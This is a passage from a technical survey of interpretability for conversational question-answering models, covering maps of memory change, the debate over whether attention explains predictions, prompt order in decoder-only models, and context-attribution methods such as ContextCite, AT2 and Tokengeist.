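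The formula for $E(S)$ depends on restoring every word at once, which is the most drastic patch in the design. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how audio-language models handle tone of voice, found that replacing the states at all positions could push the output in the wrong direction, although replacing only the state at the answer position worked as expected. If $D_{\text{all}}$ is close to $D_{\text{normal}}$, or above it, the ratio becomes meaningless, so the raw values of $D$ should appear beside it. The two scores whose difference is $D$ should appear too, because a patch that merely damages the model can change $D$ by lowering only one of them.

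*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a failed patch doesn't prove that a state is irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. In one study, these compensated for about 70% of what was lost. FlowQA's answer marks are an obvious candidate for a backup, because they can point to the right part of the passage even after the memory there has been replaced with the previous turn's. Running the test on a model trained without the marks would remove this backup.

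## Whether attention maps explain a model's answers

Researchers have tested attention maps, which show a model's attention weights at a single step, far more thoroughly than change maps. Some of the problems they found affect both kinds of map.

An attention map and a map of memory changes can highlight different words for the same question. In the news story about the FBI search, the questioner asks "Whose house was searched?" and then "In what city?" Suppose an attention layer reads the stored states directly and, for the second question, puts all its weight on three words. The numbers are invented.

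| Word in the passage | Attention weight | Cosine similarity to the previous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gaithersburg | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Giordano | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| in (from another sentence) | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The attention map would mark "Gaithersburg" most strongly, because that word contributes most of the mixture. The change map would mark "in", perhaps only because the new question contains the same word. Attention weights must also add up to 1, so one word can gain weight only if others lose it, whereas every state in the passage can change at once.

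If word $j$'s weight goes from $\alpha_j$ to $\alpha'_j$ and its state from $h_j$ to $h'_j$, the layer's output, which is the weighted sum of the states, changes by

$$\sum_j \alpha'_j\,(h'_j - h_j) + \sum_j (\alpha'_j - \alpha_j)\,h_j.$$

The sum containing $h'_j - h_j$ is the effect of the new states, and the sum containing $\alpha'_j - \alpha_j$ is the effect of moving attention between words. If the layer attended mainly to "Giordano" for the first question, the move to "Gaithersburg" comes almost entirely from the change in weights, so a change map of these states would not show it.

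### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. They think this may be the worst case, because the judge would rely on the account. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer is correct.

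Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject human labels as a test of faithfulness. Comparing change maps with CoQA's highlighted support text would therefore measure only how closely the maps match the text a person would use. A map could score low and still be faithful, because the model may have relied on the wrong part of the passage.

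### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether the words with the highest attention weights matter most to the prediction. Most of their models used a BiLSTM to encode the text and one layer of attention to combine the words' states. The tasks included classifying film reviews and medical records, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions.

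They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives averages for four of their datasets, with a range where they reported two classes separately.

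| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, words processed separately | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Artificial stories, two facts needed | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores when the model used a BiLSTM, but much better when it processed each word separately before attention. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a perfect standard, and that many irrelevant words could lower $\tau$. But the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was considerably higher on nearly every dataset.

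Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of a trained model while leaving everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but they found other weights that emphasised "was" and produced essentially the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a picture of either set of weights would be misleading.

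It was often possible to find very different attention weights that left the model's output within 0.01 of the original, or within 0.05 for question answering. The main exception was medical records that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few telling words probably determine that classification, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested trained classifiers that assigned topics to questions or star ratings to reviews. They removed an item from the attention layer by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1, then checked whether the predicted category changed. In the main models, which attend to whole sentences at the last step, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending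 on the dataset, neither removal changed the category. Repetition may be part of the reason, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight until the model's predicted category changed, and compared this with other orders. The attention order needed fewer removals than a random order, but often more than ordering by gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before attention, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the documents. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance and shouldn't be used to justify a decision.

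Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison with other measures convincing but objected to their replacement attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and searched for new ones separately for each text, so they didn't show that any single model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguish "an" explanation from "the" explanation. Finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, unless someone claimed that the first was the only one.

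Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, all on classifiers that choose between two categories. The simplest trains a model with attention weights that are always equal. On posts about hockey and baseball, this model's classification F1 was 0.934, against 0.942 with ordinary attention. Attention can't explain much when it barely improves the results, so they dropped this dataset and one other from the remaining tests. Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention maps normally vary. The maps were quite stable for short film reviews but varied a lot for medical records of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less surprising.

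For a more direct comparison, they trained an adversary, a complete model that had to match an ordinary model's predictions while producing different attention weights. Its loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, was

$$\text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ rewards more unusual attention. On IMDB, one such adversary kept an F1 of 0.906 while its attention differed from the ordinary model's by 0.405, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. Different attention with similar predictions is therefore possible even for a complete model, although the effect was smaller than Jain and Wallace's method suggested.

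The last test imposed one model's attention weights on a simpler model that processes each word on its own. If the weights identify useful words, they should help the simpler model too.

| Weights imposed on the simpler model | Diabetes, F1 | IMDB, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary attention model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
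| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights helped most and the adversary's were much worse, except on a dataset about types of anaemia, where the two did equally well. This is good evidence that trained attention contains information about which words are useful. It doesn't show that an attention map correctly describes how the original model reached a particular prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution about treating attention as the one true explanation.

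For conversational question answering, this evidence is mostly indirect, because only Jain and Wallace tested question answering. Their results on CNN articles include the weak agreement in the table, but Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights there changed the predictions considerably more than it did for classifiers with two categories. A model that has to pick one name from an article has fewer ways to reach the same prediction.

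### Later tests of attention and highlighting

Jacovi and Goldberg thought it unproductive to keep looking for counterexamples, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out and must therefore fail for some input. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. A change map might be reliable for FlowQA on CoQA but unreliable on QuAC, where the model depends more on the position of the last answer.

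*Order in the Court* (2021), a survey, lists several proposals for improving attention maps, such as training attention to concentrate on fewer words or accounting for the length of the vector that each weight multiplies. A large weight on a very short vector adds little to the mixture. The survey also cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why attention should be used for explanations when there are already methods designed to measure importance.

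In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, set negative gradients to zero, and averaged over the model's layers and attention heads. They tested this on BERT classifiers by hiding the words that each method ranked highest and measuring the change in the prediction. Raw attention performed notably worse than SHAP, a method that runs the model many times with different words hidden. The version that combined gradients with the attention from BERT's classification token performed about as well as SHAP and needed only one forward and one backward pass.

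*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) tested four highlighting methods on five language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts were designed so that the researchers could tell which text a model had used. For example, a model would answer from its training that Newport County football club is based in Newport, but the prompt contains a passage placing the club's headquarters in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage. Other prompts contain an irrelevant passage, two passages that name different wrong cities, or one relevant and one irrelevant passage.

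The ordinary attention method uses the weights of one influential head in the last layer. MechLight searches all layers for the head that most favours the model's answer over a rival answer, then shows that head's attention weights. Of the other two methods, one hides one word at a time and the other uses gradients. Each method's score for locating the answer is the average of one divided by the answer word's rank, where first place counts as 1 and second as 0.5. With two passages, MechLight scored 0.526, the gradient method 0.436 and ordinary attention 0.162. Attention and gradients were also poor indicators of whether a model had used the passage or its memory, leaving about 91% of the uncertainty unresolved when the passage contradicted the model's memory.

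Since MechLight also displays attention weights, its better results suggest that the choice of head matters a lot. But to choose the head, MechLight needs two known candidate answers, which an ordinary dialogue doesn't supply. All four methods got worse with longer texts. Given two long passages, the attention-based methods tended to favour the earlier one, while the other methods tended to favour the later one, even after Sun and colleagues swapped the passages.

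They also inspected 50 failures from each of their four datasets. In each failure, a model had copied its answer from the passage, but the answer wasn't among the five highest-ranked words. The highlights often fell on punctuation or words such as "the" in short texts, and on names and descriptions close to the answer in long ones. The highlighted "with" in Sally's story looks similar, but FlowQA's word-in-question bit could explain it, and that explanation doesn't apply to these language models.

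In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (July 2026) increased the attention that small language models give to articles, prepositions and punctuation by adding a constant to those tokens' attention scores before the model turns the scores into weights. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The change had no significant benefit in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, it improved performance by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but reduced it by up to 1.5 points at longer ones. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, it reduced performance by up to 5 points.

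Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through the information in their states and not through the attention they receive. That would be a reason to study states instead of attention weights, but the experiment is too weak to settle it. They ran each LLaMA model with only two random seeds, and confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. No model had more than 3.2 billion parameters or was trained to follow instructions. The meaning of the percentage points is also unclear, because the paper uses "degradation" both for the decline in attention with distance and for worse predictions.

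Their other main argument, that recall was the opposite of what one would expect from attention, seems to be mistaken. They asked models to recall a name from one of four similar sentences. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above the other three in 84.0% of trials, and LLaMA-3.2-1B did so in 58.5%. By that distance, average attention had fallen by 82% in OPT and 90% in LLaMA, so the model that kept more of its attention also recalled the name more reliably.

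Two papers from January 2026 also give reasons to doubt attention maps. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) followed words through the layers of transformer language models and found that by the middle layers a word's state pointed in a substantially different direction from its original vector. When they shuffled the word vectors, swapped positions or added noise, the attention maps still looked linguistically sensible. This is a useful warning about judging maps by eye, but the paper gives no figures for these results. A change of direction also doesn't prove that a state has stopped representing its word, because the model may have added context while keeping the word's identity.

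*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the debate and concludes that attention maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers should then test by removing or altering parts of the model. It seems sensible to use change maps the same way.

### Which objections apply to change maps

Removing FlowQA's memory lowers its scores on both datasets, so the memory passes the equivalent of Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test. Mapping the memory would be pointless if the model scored just as well without it.

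The objection that different explanations can accompany the same predictions does apply to maps of memory change. For example, if a word's state has two numbers and changes from (0.6, 0) to (0.6, 0.2), the cosine similarity between the two states is 0.95. A larger model could have nine copies of the unit that holds the second number, with every weight applied to each copy's output divided by nine. Its later calculations would give the same results, and therefore the same answers. But the second number would count nine times in the cosine, which would fall to 0.71. A map that highlights words with a similarity below 0.9 would highlight this word only in the larger model.

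This is a problem under a strict standard that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, where a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to Jain and Wallace also applies here, because the construction shows that such a model can exist but not that training would produce it.

A researcher could measure how much the maps vary by training FlowQA with eight random seeds and comparing the models' maps for the same dialogues, using only turns on which all eight give the same answer. Kendall's $\tau$ would show how similarly the maps rank the words by change. If the rankings differed, one model's map would be weak evidence of how FlowQA in general follows a conversation. Similar rankings would be less informative, because every model receives the same word-in-question bits and answer marks, which could produce similar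 maps by themselves. A stricter test would train an adversary to match FlowQA's answers while making its change maps as different as possible.

Weak agreement with interventions could be a worse problem for change maps than for attention maps. A word with zero attention weight contributes nothing through that step, but the model may still rely on a state that does not change, as with the sentence about Gary Giordano. No one has yet run the patching test on change maps, so the size of this problem is unknown.

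Eggen and colleagues' use of gradients suggests an improvement. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to word $j$'s state, then

$$e_j = g_j \cdot (h'_j - h_j)$$

estimates how much the change in that state raised or lowered the score. For the two invented words in the earlier comparison of answer layers, $e_j$ is exactly 0 for the word whose large change had no effect, and exactly 3 for the word whose tiny change raised the score by 3. With a real network, the estimate is reliable only for small changes. It could still be a better basis for highlighting than cosine similarity, and its sign would distinguish changes that support the answer from changes that count against it.

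Following Serrano and Smith, a researcher could restore old states one word at a time, starting with the words that changed most, until the answer changes. If ordering the words by $e_j$ regularly required fewer restorations, that would be evidence against the ordinary map, as the gradient ordering was evidence against attention.

The problem of information mixing between words applies most directly to conversational question-answering models. In Jain and Wallace's tests, attention agreed much better with gradients when the model processed words separately. In a related result, Serrano and Smith's classifiers changed their predicted category after far fewer removals when each word's state could draw on only two neighbours on either side, which suggests that a BiLSTM spreads the evidence widely across the text.

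FlowQA and GraphFlow both use a BiLSTM, so a highlight on "lonely" shows where the state changed, but a neighbouring word or a different sentence may have caused the change.

A researcher can measure how far a change spreads by switching on the word-in-question bit for a single passage word, keeping every other input fixed, and recording which states change. If switching on the bit for one "with" noticeably alters the states of the 15 nearest words, then a highlight is accurate only to within about a sentence, and the map should shade sentences instead of single words.

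### How people read highlighted words

Even a faithful map can mislead someone who misreads it. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports experiments on how well attention-based and other explanations help people understand a model, and concludes that attention can't serve as an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg cite 2019 work by Kaur and colleagues showing that even experts tend to trust explanations too much.

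Highlights can also help people use a model without showing how it works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

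Readers can also misread change maps, because they are used to highlighting that marks what is important. They may think a highlighted word is a reason for the answer when its state changed only because the conversation had left that subject. They may also assume that the model did not use an unmarked sentence. A caption such as "changed since the previous question" would help, but readers may still take highlighting to mean importance.

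An experiment could test whether change maps help people predict the model's answers. Participants would see a passage and a dialogue with the real change map, a map from a different turn, or no map, then guess the model's answer and rate their confidence. For "What did he feel?", they would choose between "lonely" and "rescued each other". The dialogues should include some that the model got wrong, so that participants can't succeed just by answering the question themselves. If the map from the other turn raised their confidence as much as the real one, people would be finding the highlighting persuasive regardless of what it marked.

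## Maps for language models whose passage states stay fixed

A change map of most current language models would be blank. These models are decoder-only, meaning a token's state can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In a dialogue about a passage, the passage usually comes before the questions, so no question can change the state of a passage word.

At turn $i$, the prompt is

$$X_i = [P, Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_{i-1}, A_{i-1}, Q_i].$$

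In the lowest layer, the state of token $j$ depends only on the token itself and its position. Each higher layer $\ell$ computes the token's new state from the states of tokens 1 to $j$ in the layer below:

$$h_j^{\ell} = F_\ell(h_1^{\ell-1}, \ldots, h_j^{\ell-1}).$$

If the states in one layer depend only on the text up to their own token, the same is true of the next layer, and so on to the top. Suppose the passage fills the first $m$ tokens. Those tokens are identical in $X_{i-1}$ and $X_i$, so for every layer and every $j \le m$,

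$$h_{i,j}^{\ell} = h_{i-1,j}^{\ell}, \qquad \cos(h_{i,j}^{\ell},\, h_{i-1,j}^{\ell}) = 1.$$

In the story about the man and his cat, the state of "lonely" is the same whether the question is about the father's death or about Willis. Using a different layer or measure of change gives the same result. The patching test for highlighted words also fails, because restoring a passage word's state from the previous turn changes nothing.

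Rounding can still push a similarity slightly below 1, because software may add numbers in a different order when the prompt gets longer. A map that uses its darkest shade for the largest change at each turn would make these errors look like a pattern.

A model can respond to a change of topic even when the map is blank. The tokens of the new question and answer have their own states, and attention can bring different information into them from the same passage states at each turn.

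### The stored keys and values

Language model software uses this result to avoid repeating computation. In each attention layer, the model multiplies the state of token $j$ by learned matrices to produce a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. It computes a query vector $q_t$ for a later token $t$ in the same way. The attention score for token $j$ is $q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, and the scores determine how much each value contributes to the attention output. Fixed states give fixed keys and values, so the software can store them in a KV cache. When the next question arrives, the model processes only the new tokens and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache.

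Like FlowQA's memory, a decoder-only model's cache has an entry for every passage word and persists between turns. But FlowQA rewrites its entries at every turn, while a decoder-only model only adds new ones at the end. Some systems delete or compress old entries to save space, but a map of those changes would only show how the system manages storage.

### When passage states can change

The derivation assumes that the text before the passage stays the same. If an application puts the question before the passage, the passage states can depend on the question, so a change map becomes possible again. The model then has to process the whole passage at every turn, because the stored keys and values are out of date. The passage also moves further down the prompt as the history grows, which could change its states even if the topic stays the same. A timestamp in the instructions above the passage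 could also alter every state below it.

Inserting the passage again after each question has a similar effect. The second copy's states can depend on the first question, and the third copy's on the first two. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2025) describes repeating the context as a common way around the left-to-right restriction. A change map could sensibly compare the third copy with the second, since the first has no earlier copy to draw on. At CoQA's average passage length and number of turns, 15 copies would total about 4,100 words.

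BERT processes text in both directions, as does the encoder of an encoder-decoder model such as Flan-T5, which processes the whole prompt before a separate decoder generates the answer. Huang and Vougiouklis's team also gave decoder-only models two-way attention within the prompt, then trained them on questions that require combining facts from two to four documents. Accuracy rose from 58.05% with ordinary attention to 62.96% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 64.34% to 64.88% for the 14B version. For a change map, the two-way region would have to include the question, because if it covered only the passage, the passage states would still be the same at every turn.

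Recurrent language models such as Mamba instead carry a single running state through the text, and each new question changes it. Unlike FlowQA's memory, this state has no separate row for each passage word, so a researcher could plot how much it changed at each turn but not which part of the passage the change belongs to. The outputs at the passage words stay fixed, as in other left-to-right models.

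### Evidence from the order of the prompt

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested how much the restriction matters for multiple-choice reading questions. They gave 21 decoder-only models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the same material in two orders. Average accuracy was 69.26% when the passage came before the question and answer options, and 54.54% when it came last, which was little better than with no passage at all.

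When the passage comes last, the options' states can't contain any information from it. The final token can still attend to both the passage and the options, but the model has to match the options to the evidence using option states computed without it.

The gap was only 2.30 points in encoder-decoder models and 0.02 in encoder-only ones. The encoder-only figure is weak evidence, because Ok and Lee imply that those models were close to guessing, and a model that guesses scores the same in either order. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that can read in both directions within a block of text, is a better comparison, and it showed almost no gap. FalconMamba-7B, a recurrent model, had a gap of 18.5 points, so the problem seems to come from reading left to right rather than from attention itself.

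They also altered the models' computations directly:

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.26% |
| Same, with attention from options to passage blocked | 42.46% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.54% |
| Same, with option states patched in from the other order | 60.49% |
| Same, with the options repeated at the end | 62.76% |

The patching result is the most useful here. Replacing only the options' states in the middle and later layers recovered 6.0 of the 14.72 points, so the information in those states does affect the answer. Blocking attention is a less clean test because it probably disrupted the model in other ways. Accuracy was 12 points lower than with the passage-last prompt, where the options also can't attend to the passage.

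Unfamiliarity with the passage-last order doesn't seem to explain the gap. The gap was nearly the same in models with and without instruction training, and five worked examples raised passage-last accuracy by only 3.1 points. The models also repeated the options correctly in 94.7% of cases, so the options were still retrievable.

This study concerns answer options, not dialogue turns, and it doesn't track states through a conversation. It does suggest that fixed passage states don't make answers worse, since the models did better with the order in which the passage states contain nothing about the question. In a further test without options, Ok and Lee gave ten models one relevant passage and four similar-looking distractors. Putting the passages before the question instead of after it raised F1 by 15.14 points. Moving the passage to the end to obtain a change map could therefore produce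 a map of a model that answers much worse.

### Comparing attributions between turns

Because the passage states don't change, a map for these models has to show something else. One option is attribution, which scores how much each passage sentence contributed to a given answer. If $a_{i,s}$ is the score of sentence $s$ for the answer at turn $i$, the map shows

$$\Delta_{i,s} = a_{i,s} - a_{i-1,s}.$$

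Suppose the questioner first asks "How did he feel after his dad died?" and the model answers "lonely". The questioner then asks "What did people say to him about Willis?", and the model answers that it was nice of him to rescue the cat. A researcher removes one sentence at a time and records how far the log-probability of the model's original answer falls. The numbers in the table are invented. Each share is a sentence's drop divided by the total drop for that turn.

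| Sentence about | Drop, turn 1 | Drop, turn 2 | Share, turn 1 | Share, turn 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the father's death | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| being lonely | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.65 |
| taking in the cat | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | +0.20 |
| what people said | 0.2 | 3.9 | 0.05 | 0.65 | +0.60 |

A drop of 2.8 means the answer became about 16 times less likely. Unlike cosine similarity, the difference has a sign, so the map can show sentences the model has started using in one colour and those it has stopped using in another.

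A map that shows only the difference between turns can hide a sentence that matters at both. In the FBI story, one sentence answers both "Whose house was searched?" and "In what city?" If its share is 0.9 at each turn, the difference is zero, so the map should also show the scores for both turns.

Shares can also mislead when the passage barely affects the answer. If the model answers from what it learned in training, the drops might be only 0.02 and 0.01, but the shares would still be 0.67 and 0.33. Printing the total drop beside the map would let readers see how small the effect is.

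Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish two kinds of attribution. A contributive source caused the model to write a statement, while a corroborative source supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and answers wrongly, that sentence is a contributive source, although nothing in the passage may support the answer. A map of how a model follows a conversation needs contributive scores for the model's own answers, including the wrong ones.

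### Four ways to compute the scores

The method that requires the least computation is to average the attention from the answer's tokens to each sentence over all layers and heads. It needs no extra model run if the software saved the attention weights. It treats every head as equally informative, which is doubtful given the earlier dispute over attention. In ContextCite's tests, averaged attention came close to the best method on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

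Average attention still has some use. In their work on combining documents, Huang and colleagues found that attention tends to peak more sharply on one of the documents when the answer is right. They ran Qwen2.5 7B with the documents in several orders and kept the answer with the highest peak, which raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%.

Averaged attention is also hard to compare between turns. Attention weights add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so the passage tends to receive less as the dialogue gets longer, and the raw score of every sentence could fall even if the topic stayed the same. Dividing each sentence's score by the total attention to the passage at that turn removes this effect.

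A second method combines attention with gradients. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowMT-Bench*, a test of long answers about medicine, finance and law, score an earlier token $j$ by

$$I_j = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\ell,h,t} A_{tj}^{(\ell,h)}\,\text{sign}\big(G_{tj}^{(\ell,h)}\big).$$

Here $A_{tj}^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention weight from answer token $t$ to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, $G$ is the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to that weight, and $Z$ is the number of terms. Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass per answer. A positive score is meant to show that attending to the token made the answer more likely.

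The formula keeps only the gradient's sign, so a weight of 0.5 counts the same whether its gradient is 0.001 or 10. It also ignores that attention to one token can grow only if attention to others shrinks. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.5, with gradients of −1 and −3. Both get negative scores, but moving attention from the second to the first would make the answer more likely.

For the useful parts of the final answer, the average score of the dialogue history was −0.0025 in Qwen2.5-7B and −0.0029 in Llama-3.1-8B. The KnowMT-Bench paper concludes that the history acts like noise, but the averages are tiny, and the formula's problems make their sign hard to interpret. The result is also weak evidence about passage sentences, because the history consists of questions and the model's own earlier answers, with no fixed passage. When researchers replaced the model's earlier answers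 with carefully checked ones on 100 finance questions, Qwen2.5-7B did better than with no history.

A third method, AT2, learns which attention heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and score a sentence by

$$a_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the head's total attention to the sentence, averaged over the answer's tokens. One of their examples asks for the length of an American football player's shortest field goal. One head in Phi-3.5-mini attends strongly to the three distances in the report of the game, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words.

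AT2 learns its coefficients by hiding random parts of the context and fitting the scores to the resulting changes in the answer's probability. With 2,000 training examples and 32 random removals for each, this takes about 64,000 forward passes per model. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass. AT2 relies on the assumption that the same heads are informative across texts. This assumption was fairly accurate, since coefficients learned on a general dataset worked about as well as ones learned on the task itself.

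ContextCite skips attention and measures the effect of removing sentences from the context. It removes each sentence with a probability of one half, records the probability $p$ of the original answer, and repeats this at least 32 times. It then fits

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_s w_s v_s,$$

where $v_s$ is 1 if sentence $s$ is present and 0 if not. The weight $w_s$ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure favours weights of zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. This is how ContextCite could score 98 sentences with 32 runs in one example, where removing them one at a time would have taken 98.

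Random subsets also help when two sentences contain the same fact. Suppose the left-hand side of the formula is 4 if at least one of them is present and −4 if neither is. Removing either one alone has no effect, so a one-at-a-time test gives both a score of 0. An ordinary linear fit over all four combinations identifies both sentences, giving each a weight of 4, although it predicts 6 instead of 4 when both are present.

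| Method | Cost per answer | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | almost nothing if the weights are saved | all heads are equally informative |
| Attention with gradient signs | one forward and one backward pass | the sign of a gradient shows whether a token helped |
| AT2 | under half a forward pass, after about 64,000 for training | the same heads are informative in every text |
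| ContextCite | 32 or more forward passes | few sentences matter and their effects add up |

For a CoQA dialogue of 15 turns, ContextCite would need about 480 forward passes, which is practical. AT2 takes less total compute after roughly 2,000 answers. In their own tests, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 matched removal-based scoring with many runs per answer and beat both averaged attention and a gradient method. However, these tests judge methods by the effects of removing text, which favours methods fitted to removals. Removing a sentence can also change how the rest of the passage is understood. For example, without the sentence that introduces Willis, a reader of the story may not know that Willis is a cat.

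### Facts that arrive through an earlier reply

All four methods can miss a passage sentence whose content the model has already repeated. Suppose the model has told the questioner that the Democratic candidate is Terry McAuliffe, and ten turns later the questioner asks for the name again. The model can copy the name from its earlier reply. Removing only the passage sentence might lower the answer's log-probability by 0.1, and removing only the reply might lower it by 0.2, because the other still contains the name. Removing both might lower it by 5. A map of the passage alone would be almost blank, although the fact came from the passage.

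*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) addresses this problem in conversations where a model also uses tools such as a booking system. In one example, an airline's assistant tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund." That claim rests on an earlier reply, in which the assistant combined the customer's health reason with an insurance entry in a booking record to work out that the customer was eligible. A single attribution pass gives its highest score to the message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance.

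Tokengeist works backwards from the claim:

1. Score every earlier turn with an ordinary attribution method, using the highest-scoring sentence in each turn.
2. Keep up to three turns.
3. If a turn is a message from the user or part of the system's instructions, stop there.
4. If it is a reply from the assistant, repeat the procedure with that reply as the text to explain.
5. If it is a tool's result, go to the assistant turn that called the tool and continue from there.

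It then removes links that score below 85% of the highest link score from the same turn. The remaining links form a graph that leads from the claim back to its original sources.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on 3,970 pieces of text in 685 conversations. Their main result is that single-pass attribution finds 11% to 38% of the original sources, while tracing back turn by turn finds 82% to 94%. Some of the detailed results fall outside these ranges. A single pass based on the similarity of text embeddings found 58.5% of sources in one of the two datasets, and the weakest attention method found as few as 71.4% with tracing. Tracing still improved every scoring method they tried.

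Scores that penalise wrong turns also rose, so the method did not find more sources only by returning more turns. With averaged attention in Llama-3.1-8B, F1 for the turns in the graph rose from 44.3 to 81.4 in one dataset and from 24.4 to 67.8 in the other. Following tool results back to their calls accounted for about a third to a half of the improvement in the links between turns, but hardly any of the improvement in finding original sources.

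GPT-5.4 selected the text to explain, and GPT-5.4 and three later OpenAI models independently drew the reference graphs. Three of the researchers reviewed a sample of 100, and people settled the 1.1% of cases in which no two models agreed closely, but no person drew a graph from scratch. The scores therefore measure agreement with the sources that language models identified, which could differ from what caused the answer.

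For a dialogue about a passage, the same procedure could treat each passage sentence as an original source. It would trace the McAuliffe answer to the earlier reply, and that reply to the sentence with the name. A map could then use solid shading for sentences that the answer draws on directly and hatching for those it draws on through an earlier reply. Tang and colleagues didn't test ordinary dialogue without tools, so it is unclear how well this would work. Short replies should make the tracing easier, but errors could build up over several steps.

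### How language models handle topic switches

Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, tested whether ten language models could recognise a change of topic. They joined the openings of unrelated conversations, so they knew exactly where the topic changed. At each turn, they asked the model whether the user was switching topic or continuing, and which earlier turns were still relevant (none, if the user was switching).

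The table gives results for five of the models on two datasets, TopiOCQA (questions and answers) and MSC (casual chat). F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how accurately a model detected switches. The carry-over rate is the share of switches where the model still listed at least one earlier turn.

| Model | F1, TopiOCQA | Carry-over, TopiOCQA | F1, MSC | Carry-over, MSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.973 | 0.3% | 0.763 | 30.9% |
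| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.6% | 0.703 | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.2% | 0.618 | 3.6% |
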